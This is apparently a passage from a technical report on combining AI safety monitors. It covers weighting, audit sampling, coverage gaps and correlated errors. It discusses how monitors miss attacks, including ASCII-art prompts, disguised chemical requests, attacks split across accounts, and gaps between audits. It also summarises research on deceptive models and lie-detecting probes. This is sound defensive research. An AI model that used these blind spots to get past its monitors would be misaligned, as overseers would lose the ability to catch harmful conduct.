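A team will usually want to review every flagged conversation and a random sample of the rest. It can learn from both if it divides each loss by that conversation's probability of review. For SBayes, the team raises the usual update factor to the power $q_{\min}/q_t$, where $q_t$ is the conversation's probability of review and $q_{\min}$ is the lowest probability in use. If the team reviews all flagged conversations and 1% of the others, a flagged conversation changes the weights about a hundredth as much as one from the random sample. Reviews of flagged conversations are plentiful but provide little information about what the system misses.

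Audits are also more informative when the monitors disagree. If all the awake monitors give the same score, they have the same loss, so the outcome can't change their relative weights. A team could audit 10% of the conversations with large disagreements and 0.5% of the rest. The second rate should stay above zero, because otherwise the audits would never find attacks that every monitor misses.

Choosing adaptively which outcomes to check can greatly reduce the number of checks. In a simulation with 50,000 rounds and 225 experts, *Adaptive Selective Sampling for Online Prediction with Experts* (2023) found that a forecaster that chose when to collect outcomes collected far fewer than one that collected them all, with only slightly more regret.

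Reviews that happen before the system acts are more useful than later ones. *Online Learning with Sublinear Best-Action Queries* (2024) studies a learner that can ask for the best action on $k$ of $T$ rounds and sees losses only on those rounds. Ordinary feedback on $k$ rounds gives regret of order $T/\sqrt{k}$, the same rate as for random audits. Best-action queries reduce this to $T^2/k^2$ once $k$ exceeds about $T^{2/3}$. For a million conversations, that threshold is 10,000 reviews. With 100,000 reviews, regret is about 3,200 with ordinary feedback and 100 with best-action queries, ignoring constants.

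Rare attacks remain hard to learn from. If ten attacks a day get past the system, a 1% audit finds one every ten days on average, and the combiner then counts it as 100 attacks.

### Estimating accuracy from agreement

Audits might supply 100 outcomes a day, but the monitors produce thousands of verdicts that a builder can compare with each other. In 1979, Dawid and Skene published a method for estimating observers' error rates from such comparisons, without knowing any true answers.

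The simplest version needs three monitors. Write monitor $i$'s verdict as $v_i = 1$ for harmful and $-1$ for harmless, and the truth $y$ in the same way. Suppose that monitor $i$ is right with probability $p_i$ on harmful and harmless inputs alike, and that the monitors are conditionally independent. The average of $v_i y$ is then

$$a_i = p_i - (1-p_i) = 2p_i - 1$$

Since $y^2 = 1$, the product $v_i v_j$ equals $(v_i y)(v_j y)$, and by independence its average is

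$$m_{ij} = a_i a_j$$

The builder can measure $m_{ij}$ without knowing $y$, because it is the share of inputs on which the two monitors agree minus the share on which they disagree. Three monitors give three such equations in three unknowns, and multiplying two of them and dividing by the third leaves

$$a_1 = \sqrt{\frac{m_{12}\,m_{13}}{m_{23}}}$$

Suppose the true accuracies are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, so the values of $a_i$ are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4:

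| Pair | How often they agree | $m_{ij}$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 74% | 0.48 |
| 1 and 3 | 66% | 0.32 |
| 2 and 3 | 62% | 0.24 |

For the first monitor, $0.48 \times 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64$. Its square root is 0.8, which gives an accuracy of (1 + 0.8)/2, or 90%. The same formula recovers 80% and 70% for the other two. The builder can then weight each monitor's verdict by $\ln\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}$, which gives weights of 2.20, 1.39 and 0.85.

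Reversing every verdict would leave all the agreement rates unchanged, so the method can't distinguish three good monitors from three that are reliably wrong. The builder has to assume that most of the monitors are better than chance. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) decides which label is which by comparing the result with majority votes.

*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) describes Dawid and Skene's full method, which gives each rater a table giving the probability of each answer for each true label, so error rates can differ between true labels. The algorithm uses the current tables to estimate the probability of each true label for every item, then re-estimates the tables from those probabilities, and repeats until the estimates settle.

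#### When harm is rare

Separate error rates matter in oversight, because a monitor's accuracy on harmless conversations says little about its misses. Let $J_i$ be the share of harmful conversations that monitor $i$ flags minus the share of harmless ones it flags. If a share $\pi$ of conversations is harmful and the monitors are conditionally independent, the covariance between two monitors' flags (1 for a flag, 0 for none) is

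$$\pi(1-\pi)\,J_i J_j$$

The three-monitor formula then gives $\pi(1-\pi)J_1^2$, so the builder needs to know $\pi$ to get $J_1$. With $\pi = 0.001$ and $J_i = 0.7$ for both monitors, their covariance is only 0.0005. If they also share false positives on one in 2,000 harmless conversations, the covariance doubles, and both monitors look better at catching attacks than they are. Agreement between monitors is therefore an unreliable way to estimate how often they miss attacks, unless the builder first selects a sample in which attacks are common.

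#### When monitors abstain

In 2016, Ratner and colleagues introduced data programming, which applies the same idea to labelling functions, short programs that each vote on some examples and abstain on others. The builder measures agreement between each pair of monitors only on the inputs where both vote. This assumes that a monitor is equally accurate on the inputs it shares with each of the others. The assumption fails if, say, the probe is more accurate on conversations that contain code, and those are the only ones where both it and the code critic vote.

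Small overlaps are a bigger problem. Suppose monitors 2 and 3 in the example both give a verdict on only 20 conversations. The standard error of $m_{23}$ is then about 0.22, so an estimate one standard error from the truth could be 0.46 or 0.02. An estimate of 0.46 gives monitor 1 an accuracy of 79%, while 0.02 gives it about 180%, which is impossible. With 2,000 shared conversations, estimates one standard error from the truth give 88% and 92%.

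If a biology classifier and a cyber-misuse probe never both give a verdict on the same conversation, $m_{23}$ doesn't exist. Comparing each with the general judge gives only two equations for three unknowns. A value of 0.48 for the judge and the classifier could mean that the judge is 80% accurate and the classifier 90%, or the reverse. A second general judge would complete the set of three if it doesn't make the same mistakes as the first. Alternatively, the team can use audits to measure the judge's accuracy on biology, calculate $a_i$ from it, and divide $m_{ij}$ by $a_i$ to get the classifier's $a_j$.

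#### Tests on language-model verifiers

The strongest recent result comes from Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2025), in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*. Their system, Weaver, chooses among 100 answers that Llama 3.3 70B wrote to the same question, using 33 imperfect verifiers (language models prompted as judges, and reward models, which score how good an answer is). Weaver turns each score into a yes or a no, drops verifiers that say yes or no to almost everything, and finds the accuracies that best explain how often each pair agrees. Averaged over four sets of mathematics, science and general knowledge questions, the results were:

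| Method of choosing an answer | Correct |
|---|---|
| First answer | 68.4% |
| Average score of ten highly rated reward models | 69.1% |
| Most common answer | 72.2% |
| Weaver | 87.7% |
| Perfect verifier | 91.9% |

Weaver still needs some labels to estimate what share of answers is correct and to set each verifier's threshold. With every threshold fixed at 0.5, it scored 79.0%. Labelling 1% of the questions raised that to 84.5%, and 5% raised it to 87.5%, after which more labels didn't help. Keeping all the verifiers instead of dropping the uninformative ones lowered the score to 79.4%.

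Making separate estimates for each kind of question can also reduce accuracy. When Saad-Falcon and colleagues split the questions into five groups by difficulty and fitted each group separately, average accuracy fell from 85.8% to 79.3%, although splitting helped with a smaller model whose verifiers were less consistent. Using separate weights for each topic carries the same risk.

Weaver's task is much easier than oversight because every verifier scores every answer, so any two can be compared on the same answers. Correct answers are also common.

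Weighting monitors by their agreement also requires enough items that they have scored in common. *AGORA* (Ahn, 2026) tested groups of five language-model judges on summaries, dialogue and translations, and measured how closely the ranking from their combined scores matched human ratings (1 is a perfect match). On 50 items, with groups chosen at random, Dawid and Skene's method did worse than a plain average on all three tasks: 0.501 against 0.510, 0.703 against 0.715, and 0.423 against 0.442. On the full set of 1,600 summaries, with a fixed group of judges, it did better than the average, at 0.555 against 0.521.

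The method needs many items because it estimates a table for each judge, with 25 entries on a five-point scale. Ahn's alternative, AGORA, estimates five numbers for each judge: four thresholds for how the judge uses the scale and one for how closely its scores follow the quality of the item. On 50 items, AGORA matched or beat the average on all three tasks. Its advantage was largest when some judges agreed with the rest much more than others did. A builder can check for this before collecting any labels.

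#### Weights from a few labels

If audits provide some labels for each monitor, the builder can use them directly. Li (2026), in *Calibrate, Don't Curate*, gives judge $i$'s verdict a weight of

$$\ln\frac{c_i + 1}{n_i - c_i + 1}$$

where $n_i$ is the number of labelled items on which the judge gave a verdict and $c_i$ is the number it got right. A judge with no labels gets a weight of 0. One that is right on nine of ten gets 1.61, and one that is right on 90 of 100 gets 2.11, close to the 2.20 for a known accuracy of 90%. Missing verdicts simply drop out, so the formula suits specialists that abstain.

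Li compared the label-based weights with other methods on pairs of answers for which the better one was known. With 38 judges and labels for half of the 350 pairs, a majority vote was right 70.4% of the time, Dawid and Skene's method 70.9%, and the label-based weights 73.9%. Keeping only the three judges that did best on the labelled pairs raised accuracy to 80.3%. With 104 judges and many more labels, the methods ranked in the same order, at 90.2%, 92.7%, 93.6% and 95.7%. Dawid and Skene's method, which relies only on agreement between judges, improved little on the majority vote in the smaller set, partly because judges often make the same mistakes.

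#### What disagreement proves on its own

Some conclusions need no assumption about independence. If two monitors disagree on 60 of 200 conversations, exactly one of them is wrong each time, so at least one has made 30 or more mistakes. *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) extends this reasoning to alarms that go off when no set of true answers would let every judge meet a required accuracy. In one test, GPT-4 compared 25 pairs of answers and called only three of the pairs ties. If eight pairs were ties, it recognized at most three of them.

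These alarms show that some judge is failing, but not necessarily which one. Complete agreement doesn't prove that the judges are right, since they could all be wrong.

### AEGIS

*AEGIS* (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt to use expert weighting for content moderation. Its three experts are language models that the team trained on 11,000 labelled examples. Two are versions of the safety classifier Llama Guard, a "defensive" one that treats ambiguous content as unsafe and a "permissive" one that treats it as safe. The third is a 43-billion-parameter model from Nvidia, also trained to be defensive.

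The best expert depends on the data, which is the main reason to learn the weights. The table gives each expert's F1 score, which is high only if the expert catches most unsafe content and most of its flags are correct:

| Expert | OpenAI's moderation data | AEGIS test data |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard, defensive | 0.68 | 0.85 |
| Llama Guard, permissive | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| Nvidia model, defensive | 0.71 | 0.89 |

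AEGIS combines the three experts' verdicts with exponential weights. Ghosh and colleagues ran it on OpenAI's moderation data, one prompt at a time, with GPT-4 providing the feedback. Their graphs show the system approaching the best expert's performance. A second version, which adds an amount to every weight after each update, switched more easily when a different expert became the best.

With a learning rate of 0.05 and the 1,680 prompts in that dataset, the standard bound allows about 32 more mistakes than the best expert makes. Mistakes are counted against GPT-4's judgments, so the algorithm finds the expert that agrees most with GPT-4. On a separate set of 100 dangerous prompts, GPT-4 recognized 89%, while the three experts recognized between 97% and 100%. Feedback from a model that misses more than the experts do can shift weight towards the wrong expert. Ghosh and colleagues expect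 a human compliance team to give the feedback in practice.

Because people can't check everything, one proposal is to alternate between short phases with feedback, when all the experts run and the weights change, and much longer phases when only the best expert runs. Feedback during the short phases covers passed inputs as well as flagged ones, which avoids the apple tasting problem. However, the weights can't respond to a change in the traffic until the next short phase.

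AEGIS has all three of its experts judge every input and cover the same categories of harm, rather than treating them as specialists. Each expert has to answer "safe" or "unsafe" even for ambiguous content, where a specialist could abstain.

### When a monitor's reliability changes

Updating the monitored model changes the activations that a probe reads, which can turn an excellent probe into a poor one. SBayes responds slowly because it gives old evidence as much influence as new. Suppose the probe's log loss was 0.05 lower than the judge's on each of 2,000 audited conversations, and after an update it is 0.05 higher. SBayes needs another 2,000 audited conversations before the two weights are equal again. If the probe gives a score on 2,000 conversations a day and reviewers audit 1% of them, that takes 100 days.

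#### Switching specialists

Freund and colleagues handle changes in reliability by making a copy of each monitor for every possible pair of start and end rounds. Each copy abstains outside its interval. If the probe is best for 6,000 rounds and the judge for the next 4,000, one copy of each, active in turn, matches that history, so the SBayes theorem applies.

There are infinitely many copies, but all the awake copies of one monitor give the same score, so the combiner needs only their total weight. Up to a factor shared by all monitors, that total starts at 1 and changes after each round to

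$$S_i^{\text{new}} = 1 + r_i S_i$$

where $r_i$ is the probability that the monitor gave to the outcome divided by the probability that the combiner gave to it, or 1 if the monitor abstained. The added 1 is the copy that starts on the next round with a clean record. After round $t$, the totals add up to $N(t+1)$. The rule is therefore the same as running SBayes and then, after each round, redistributing a share $1/(t+1)$ of the total weight equally among all the monitors.

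Because of this, no monitor's weight can fall below $1/(N(t+1))$. With four monitors and 2,000 audited rounds, the judge's weight stays at or above about one in 8,000. It then takes at most 180 audited conversations, or nine days instead of 100, for the judge's weight to catch up with the failing probe's.

#### The cost of each switch

Suppose the history has $k$ segments, each with its own best monitor. Freund and colleagues bound the extra log loss over $T$ rounds with $N$ monitors by $k\ln(N/k) + 2k\ln T$ plus smaller terms. With four monitors, 10,000 rounds and three segments, the main terms come to 56. Adding up the loss from redistributing shares gives a tighter bound for the same rule, $k\ln(NT)$, or 32. An algorithm given $k$ and $T$ in advance could achieve $k\ln N + (k-1)\ln(T/k)$, or 20.

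Fixed Share, an earlier algorithm by Herbster and Warmuth, redistributes the same share on every round. A larger share lets a newly reliable monitor take over faster, but it also keeps giving weight to monitors that have done badly. For four monitors and 10,000 rounds, the limits on extra log loss are:

| Share redistributed each round | No switches | 2 switches | 100 switches |
|---|---|---|---|
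| 0.0001 | 2.4 | 24 | 1,062 |
| 0.01 | 102 | 114 | 700 |
| $1/(t+1)$ | 11 | 32 | 1,070 |

Stable weights are better unless switches are very frequent. At 100 audits a day, 10,000 audited rounds take 100 days, so 100 switches would mean one a day. The falling share is a reasonable default when the builder doesn't know how often reliability will change.

For losses between 0 and 1, Jun and colleagues start new copies of a learning algorithm at regular intervals and treat each one as a sleeping expert. The intervals have lengths 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, so only 14 copies are awake at round 10,000. With $m$ switches, the regret is of order $\sqrt{mT(\ln N + \ln T)}$, and the builder doesn't need to know $m$. With two switches, four monitors and full feedback, the regret bound is about 460 over 10,000 rounds, ignoring constants. Auditing only 1% of conversations would multiply the bound by ten, to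 nearly half the number of rounds, so a team with few audits can't rely on this guarantee to track frequent changes.

#### Changes with a known date

A developer knows when it is about to replace the model, so it can reset all the weights to equality on that date instead of waiting for them to adapt. The reset adds at most $\ln N$, or 1.39 for four monitors, whereas the limit for a switch at an unknown time was up to 10.6. Better still, the developer can run the new model on prompts that reviewers have already labelled, recompute the probe's scores and make the probe abstain until it passes. Labels that depend only on the prompt remain valid, but reviewers have to read the new model's replies to update labels that depend on them.

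Changes in users or attackers have no such date, but agreement between monitors can give an early warning of them. Suppose the 90% monitor in the earlier example drops to 80%. Its agreement with one of the other monitors falls from 74% to 68%, and with the other from 66% to 62%. Those two still agree with each other 62% of the time, which identifies the monitor that changed. Over 2,000 conversations, both falls are well outside the range of chance, whereas 20 audits would show about four mistakes instead of two, which could easily be luck. Agreement gives a much weaker warning of missed attacks, because attacks are so rare that a probe could stop catching them and still agree with the other monitors almost as often as before.

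## Inputs on which no monitor speaks

The methods in the last four sections all need at least one verdict. A coverage gap is a kind of input on which no competent monitor gives a verdict. Every monitor may abstain, which leaves a blank in the logs, or a monitor may give a confident verdict on something it can't judge, which gets logged like any other verdict.

### The assumption that some specialist is awake

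SBayes divides by the total weight of the awake monitors, so if none is awake, the forecast is 0/0. Giving each sleeping monitor the combiner's own forecast doesn't help, because the equation then reduces to $\hat y = \hat y$, which every number satisfies.

The theorems exclude inputs on which every monitor abstains. Freund and colleagues define their general conversion only for a nonempty set of awake specialists, and Orabona assumes that at least one expert is always active. *Contribution of expert aggregation to temperature prediction part II* also assumes that the awake experts have positive total weight. This assumption can fail even when a monitor is awake, if an earlier score of exactly 0 reduced its weight to 0.

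Sun and colleagues note that the theory loses nothing by making the assumption, since regret against a monitor counts only the rounds when that monitor is awake. This is a problem for oversight, because regret then ignores any input on which every monitor abstains. Suppose the general judge is removed from the four-monitor stream, and the three specialists all abstain on 6,000 of the day's 10,000 conversations, including three attacks. The combiner has the same regret against each specialist whether it allows or blocks all 6,000.

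### Choosing a default

The software must pass, block or send for review each of those 6,000 conversations. This example uses the costs from the section on abstention: 1,000 for passing a harmful input, 10 for blocking a harmless one and 1 for a review by a person who is always right. It also assumes that a general monitor would miss 20% of the attacks and flag 1% of the harmless conversations.

| Default | Cost per day | Main weakness |
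|---|---|---|
| Allow | 3,000 | Every attack gets through |
| Block | 59,970 | 5,997 harmless conversations stop |
| Send to a person | 6,000 | Needs 6,000 reviews a day |
| Use a general monitor and block what it flags | 1,200, plus computing | Repeats the monitor's own mistakes |

The first three rows apply Chow's rule, but use the harm rate across all conversations on which every monitor abstains instead of the probability that a particular conversation is harmful. Allowing these conversations has a lower expected loss than human review if fewer than one in 1,000 is harmful, and a lower expected loss than blocking if fewer than about one in 100 is. Here the rate is one in 2,000, so allowing has the lowest expected loss of the three. In practice, nobody knows this rate until reviewers have audited some of these conversations.

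Having a person review every input on which all monitors abstain costs only twice as much as allowing them all, but a team that can read 100 conversations a day can't read 6,000. Human review makes more sense for a small group of these inputs where a miss would be very serious.

Blocking suits an assistant with a narrow purpose. Nasrabadi's classifiers for a bank's chatbot include one that flags messages unrelated to banking, such as political content. The developer of a general assistant can't list the expected topics. A milder form of blocking is to let a less capable model answer, as Anthropic does when its biology classifier flags a request.

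The right response also depends on why no monitor gave an output. If a monitor crashed or timed out, the system can run it again and hold the reply until it finishes. Allowing the conversation to continue unchecked would reward anyone who had caused the crash.

#### Adding a monitor that always speaks

The theorems cover inputs on which every specialist abstains if we add a general monitor that never abstains. *Advancing subgroup fairness via sleeping experts*, for example, combines experts that are awake only for one group with global experts that are awake on every round, which gives a regret bound for the whole stream.

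With the general judge back in the stream, SBayes has a forecast for every input, and its total log loss exceeds the judge's by at most $\ln 4$, or 1.39. But on the 6,000 conversations where the specialists abstain, the forecast is the judge's score, and the judge's weight doesn't change. A high weight therefore shows that the judge did well compared with the specialists on conversations they also scored, but it isn't evidence of how well the judge does on these 6,000.

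A program that scored every input 0.001 would satisfy the theorem equally well, but it would allow all of them under any sensible blocking threshold.

### How good general monitors are

The BELLS project, run by the French AI safety centre CeSIA, has compared specialized safety tools with general language models twice. In the first study, Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn (2025), in *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection*, asked general models whether a prompt was harmful and ran commercial and open-source safety tools on the same prompts. These are some of the detection rates for harmful requests made directly, with about 30 prompts in each category:

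| System | Malware and hacking | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Expert advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM Guard | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Prompt Guard | 7% | 0% | 0% |
| Lakera Guard | 90% | 63% | 43% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 80% | 70% | 47% |
| GPT-4 | 97% | 100% | 30% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 100% | 100% | 20% |

The zeros are less surprising given that Prompt Guard detects jailbreaks, and a plain question about making a bomb isn't one. Its negative verdict is correct for that task, but a combiner that treated it as "harmless" would be badly wrong. The general models did far better on weapons and hacking, but they flagged less than a third of the prompts in the expert advice category, where two of the specialized tools did better.

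The second study, *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026), tested 33 systems. On 1,400 direct requests, a specialized classifier, Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B, caught 94.9% of the harmful ones with no false positives and took 0.19 seconds. The best general model, gpt-oss-120b, caught 93.5% with 0.3% false positives and took 0.72 seconds. The difference in detection wasn't statistically significant. Qwen3Guard is "specialized" in the sense that its developers trained it for moderation, but it covers every category of harm in the test. The monitor that never abstains could therefore be a classifier like this one instead of a large general model.

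General models kept an advantage on jailbreaks. Waibl and colleagues applied jailbreak techniques such as role-play and encoding to both harmful and harmless requests. The median specialized detector flagged 50.4% of the harmless ones, compared with 14.2% for the median general model, apparently because the detectors react to the techniques themselves. A specialized detector did better on prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. PIGuard, a small detector dedicated to this attack, caught 92.1% of injections with 0.3% false positives, and no general model caught more than 69.2%. However, the general models were instructed to look for harm, and their instructions didn't mention injection.

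Specialized and general monitors both missed many attacks drawn as ASCII art (pictures made of keyboard characters). Median detection was 43.1% for specialized systems and 10.1% for general ones. The two detectors that caught most of these attacks also flagged most harmless ASCII art. An always-on monitor would have returned a verdict on all of these prompts, so the logs would have shown full coverage.

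A newer general model may not help. GPT-5.4 had fewer false positives than GPT-5.2 on the jailbreak tests (12.5% against 15.9%), but it also caught fewer attacks (86.4% against 90.5%). In four of the other five pairs that Waibl and colleagues compared, the newer or larger model also had fewer false positives, and detection rarely rose. The study doesn't cover the stronger models released since.

A general monitor fails on some inputs because they don't contain the evidence it needs. *The Geometry of Lies* (2026) describes results from Liars' Bench, a collection of honest and dishonest replies by language models. The best detector overall was a language model that read the transcripts, but it couldn't detect lies in which a model denied knowing something, because a transcript doesn't show what the model knows. A probe might do better because it reads the model's activations.

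### Confident verdicts outside a monitor's domain

*What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) tested the safety classifier Llama Guard 3 on a curated set of policy violations, where it caught 85% and wrongly blocked 9% of harmless inputs. In a second test, it caught 54% of malicious instructions hidden in material that an agent reads, and wrongly blocked 10% of harmless inputs. A developer who watched only the false positive rate would have noticed almost no change.

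Deception probes have had the most thorough tests of this kind. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained probes on four open-weight models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. In the training transcripts, the system prompt told the model either to answer truthfully or to deceive the user about whether a statement was true. They then tested the probes, without retraining, on three other kinds of lie:

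- The model claims the opposite of its established description of itself.
- The model denies knowing an answer because the user has stated a harmful purpose.
- Under the same pressure, the model picks a different answer from the one it normally gives.

With the most data and full access to the activations, the average AUC was 0.99 on the kind of lie used in training and 0.67 on the others. On the last kind of lie, it was 0.49 for Llama and 0.47 for Mistral, which is no better than guessing.

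Beyond about 560 transcripts, adding more training data of the same kind kept raising accuracy on the familiar lies but slightly lowered it on the new ones. A developer who tested only on familiar lies would have missed the decline. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the extra data fitted the probe more closely to one way of lying.

Part of the drop may come from bad labels. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) found errors in the labels for lies told under this kind of pressure. They also doubted that earlier models trained to lie believed the opposite of what they said. So they trained 13 models to hide something, such as a belief that the user is female, and kept only cases where the model's written reasoning showed the belief.

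Three detectors that read activations or output probabilities scored between 0.81 and 0.85 in balanced accuracy when a prompt told a model to lie. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed, so 0.5 is chance. On the models trained to lie, the detectors scored between 0.50 and 0.65. A language model that read the reasoning scored 0.82, but the test favored it because Cooney and colleagues had selected beliefs that were visible in the reasoning.

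#### Why a wrong verdict is worse than silence

Suppose a probe flags 85% of lies and 15% of honest answers on the data used to set its weight. By the method in the section on fixed weights, the absence of a flag has a likelihood ratio of 0.15/0.85, or about 0.18. If one answer in 100 is a lie, the combined score then gives an unflagged answer a 0.18% probability of being a lie. On a new kind of lie where the probe does no better than chance, the correct ratio is 1 and the correct probability is still 1%, so the score is more than five times too low. If the probe had abstained because the input was outside its domain, the score would have stayed at 1%.

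#### What transfers and what doesn't

Despite these failures, some probes work beyond their training set. In *Rift* (2026), probes trained on lies about one subject (geography, science or history) separated lies from honest answers perfectly on the other two. The model had only 1.5 billion parameters, and all the lies came from the same prompt template.

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in a 70-billion-parameter model. Probes trained on any one of five kinds of truth, such as facts about the world, logic or fiction, worked well on the other four. They scored about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, where the model changes its answer to agree with the user, and no better when the user had asked for false statements, so that a true one counted as the lie. Changing the subject therefore seems to hurt the probes less than changing why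 or how the model lies. A builder who defines a deception probe's domain by subject alone would include cases where the probe's output is little better than a guess.

Broader training can fix much of this. When Ying and colleagues trained one probe on all the kinds of deception together, it did well on every one. Natarajan and colleagues trained a separate probe on part of each of their ten deception datasets and tested it on the rest of that dataset. Nine of the ten probes scored at least 0.993, far above the generic probe's average. The activations therefore contained enough information, but the generic probe had not been trained on the right examples. Broader training works only for kinds of deception that the developer has already thought of and collected examples of.

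### Mapping coverage

The first step in finding gaps is to count how often every specialist abstains, overall and for each type of input. For the invented stream, the result might be:

| Type of conversation | Conversations per day | No specialist verdict | Share silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer security and other code | 3,600 | 300 | 8% |
| Biology | 500 | 50 | 10% |
| Chemistry | 200 | 190 | 95% |
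| Other topics | 5,000 | 4,900 | 98% |
| Any topic, not in English | 700 | 560 | 80% |
| Total | 10,000 | 6,000 | 60% |

The overall figure of 60% is a poor measure of risk. Most of the conversations on which every monitor abstains are about topics such as gardening, where no specialist is needed. Chemistry accounts for only 190 of these conversations, or 3%, but missing a request for help with a chemical weapon could do more harm than everything else in the table.

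The table also overstates coverage, because it counts every verdict, whether or not the monitor is reliable on that type of input. The specialists scored 140 of the non-English conversations. If nobody has tested them in other languages, those 140 belong in the gap as well. The builder therefore needs a second table that shows each monitor's detection rate in tests on each type of input. The Gemini probe that labelled nearly all very long inputs harmless would have full coverage of those inputs in the first table but a very poor detection rate in the second.

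#### Leaving one category out

Ordinary tests give inflated scores because the test examples come from the same sources as the training examples. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) measured the effect with 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets of attacks and harmless text. A probe on Llama 3.1 8B scored an AUC of 0.996 on a random split of the prompts, but 0.912 when each dataset in turn was left out of training and used for testing. In the second test, a random harmless prompt outscored a random attack 22 times as often as in the first.

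The probe had partly learned to recognize the datasets. Six contained only attacks and five only harmless text, so identifying a prompt's source revealed its label. A separate classifier identified the source 96.6% of the time. Across four models, the gap between the two tests ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points. Reweighting the examples and other standard remedies didn't close it.

Leaving out one dataset mostly tests whether a monitor detects familiar attacks from a new source. To imitate a new kind of attack, the developer has to leave out a whole category, such as every dataset of hidden instructions, and Fomin describes this version too. For a specialist, the test should also record abstentions. Suppose one monitor flags 60 of 200 attacks from the missing category, abstains on 120 and passes 20. Another flags 100 and passes 100. The second monitor has the higher detection rate. But if a general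 judge catches 70% of the attacks on which the first monitor abstains, the first monitor and the judge together catch 144 attacks, while the second monitor catches 100.

These tests estimate how well the monitors would perform on a new category that resembles the ones the developer left out. They can't include categories that nobody has thought of, and random audits of real traffic are one of the few ways to find those.

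### What a clean audit establishes

Suppose reviewers read $n$ randomly chosen silent conversations and find nothing harmful. Rearranging the formula for certifying a false-positive rate, from the section on abstention, gives a 95% upper limit $p$ on the share of silent conversations that are harmful:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

For 3,000 audits, the limit is 0.1%. In a million silent conversations, that still allows 1,000 harmful ones. Finding even one or two raises the limit quickly:

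| Harmful conversations found in 3,000 audits | 95% upper limit | Harmful conversations allowed per million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10% | 1,000 |
| 1 | 0.16% | 1,600 |
| 2 | 0.21% | 2,100 |

The true rate may be far below the limit, but an audit that finds no harmful conversations is weak evidence of that. If one silent conversation in 10,000 were harmful, an audit of 3,000 would still find none 74% of the time.

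The calculation assumes that reviewers recognize every harmful conversation they read. If they miss one in five, the limit rises to 0.125%, or 1,250 per million.

With the costs used earlier, allowing inputs on which every monitor abstains is cheaper than human review if fewer than 0.1% of them are harmful. Auditing 3,000 of these inputs and finding no harm is just enough to support allowing them, and takes a team 30 days at 100 a day. For a harm a thousand times as costly, the rate would have to be below one in a million. Showing that would take about three million audits with no harm found, or 82 years at the same pace. Audits alone therefore can't justify allowing these inputs on topics where the worst harms are possible. The developer needs a competent monitor for those topics, or has to restrict them.

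### Auditing some inputs more heavily

A random sample of 3,000 silent conversations would include only about 95 on chemistry. A stratified audit sets the number for each type of input separately, so the team could read 1,000 on chemistry and 2,000 on everything else. If reviewers find nothing harmful, the limits are:

| Plan | Limit for chemistry | Harmful chemistry conversations allowed per day | Limit for the rest | Harmful conversations allowed per day in the rest |
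|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 3.1% | 5.9 | 0.10% | 6.0 |
| Stratified | 0.3% | 0.6 | 0.15% | 8.7 |

Stratifying makes the limit for chemistry ten times as strict and the limit for everything else 50% looser. This is worthwhile if chemical attacks are much more serious than others. Each limit holds with 95% confidence on its own. With ten types of input, each type needs about 1.8 times as many audits for all ten limits to hold together with 95% confidence.

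The team can also stratify its audits by the general judge's score. A judge that isn't accurate enough to block anything may still rank conversations usefully. Suppose one silent conversation in 10,000 is harmful, and the 5% with the highest scores contain 60% of the harmful ones. Then 3,000 random audits would find 0.3 harmful conversations on average, and 3,000 within the top 5% would find 3.6. Concentrating audits this way is much better for finding examples to build a new monitor from. But it doesn't put a limit on the rate of harmful conversations in the other 95%, where an attack in ASCII art might well be, so some of the audits should stay random.

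The team can only stratify by distinctions it can already draw. When attackers refer to chemical reagents as food flavorings, the conversation falls under "other topics", which the stratified plan audits less than the random one did. Reviewers who read one conversation at a time will also miss a project that an attacker has split into harmless-looking questions across many accounts. An audit also covers only past traffic, so an attacker who discovers a gap the day after an audit ends can use it thousands of times before the next audit.

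An audit of inputs on which every monitor abstained misses conversations that a monitor confidently but wrongly passed. To find those, the team has to sample from everything the system allowed, including conversations with very low scores.

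## Monitors that make the same mistakes

An attack that gets past one monitor often gets past the others too. Adding up log-likelihood ratios, as in the section on fixed weights, assumes this happens no more often than it would by chance. If monitors share mistakes, the sum overcounts the evidence from each extra verdict, and all the monitors can be wrong at once.

### Counting effective votes

Suppose a developer records a 1 for each input that a monitor gets wrong and a 0 for each one it gets right. The error correlation between monitors $i$ and $j$ is the ordinary correlation between their two records:

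$$r_{ij} = \frac{P(\text{both wrong}) - e_i e_j}{\sqrt{e_i(1-e_i)\,e_j(1-e_j)}}$$

where $e_i$ is monitor $i$'s error rate. The correlation is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if both monitors fail on exactly the same inputs. For example, if two monitors each miss 20% of attacks independently, both miss 4%. With a correlation of 0.391 between their misses, both miss 10.3%, so a rule that flags whatever either monitor flags lets through about two and a half times as many attacks.

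The number of effective votes extends this to a panel. If $k$ monitors have errors with variance $\sigma^2$ and a mean pairwise correlation of $r$, the error of their average has variance $\sigma^2(1+(k-1)r)/k$. For $n$ independent monitors, it would be $\sigma^2/n$. Setting the two equal gives

$$n = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\,r}$$

For nine judges with $r = 0.391$, this is $9/4.128$, or 2.18. Adding more judges with the same correlation can never raise the number above $1/r$:

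| Mean correlation | 3 judges | 9 judges | 32 judges | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 9 | 32 | None |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 5.0 | 7.8 | 10 |
| 0.391 | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 | 2.6 |

The number of effective votes measures how much averaging reduces noise, not how accurate the panel is. A panel with two effective votes from excellent monitors can be more accurate than one with five from poor monitors.

### Nine judges, two effective votes

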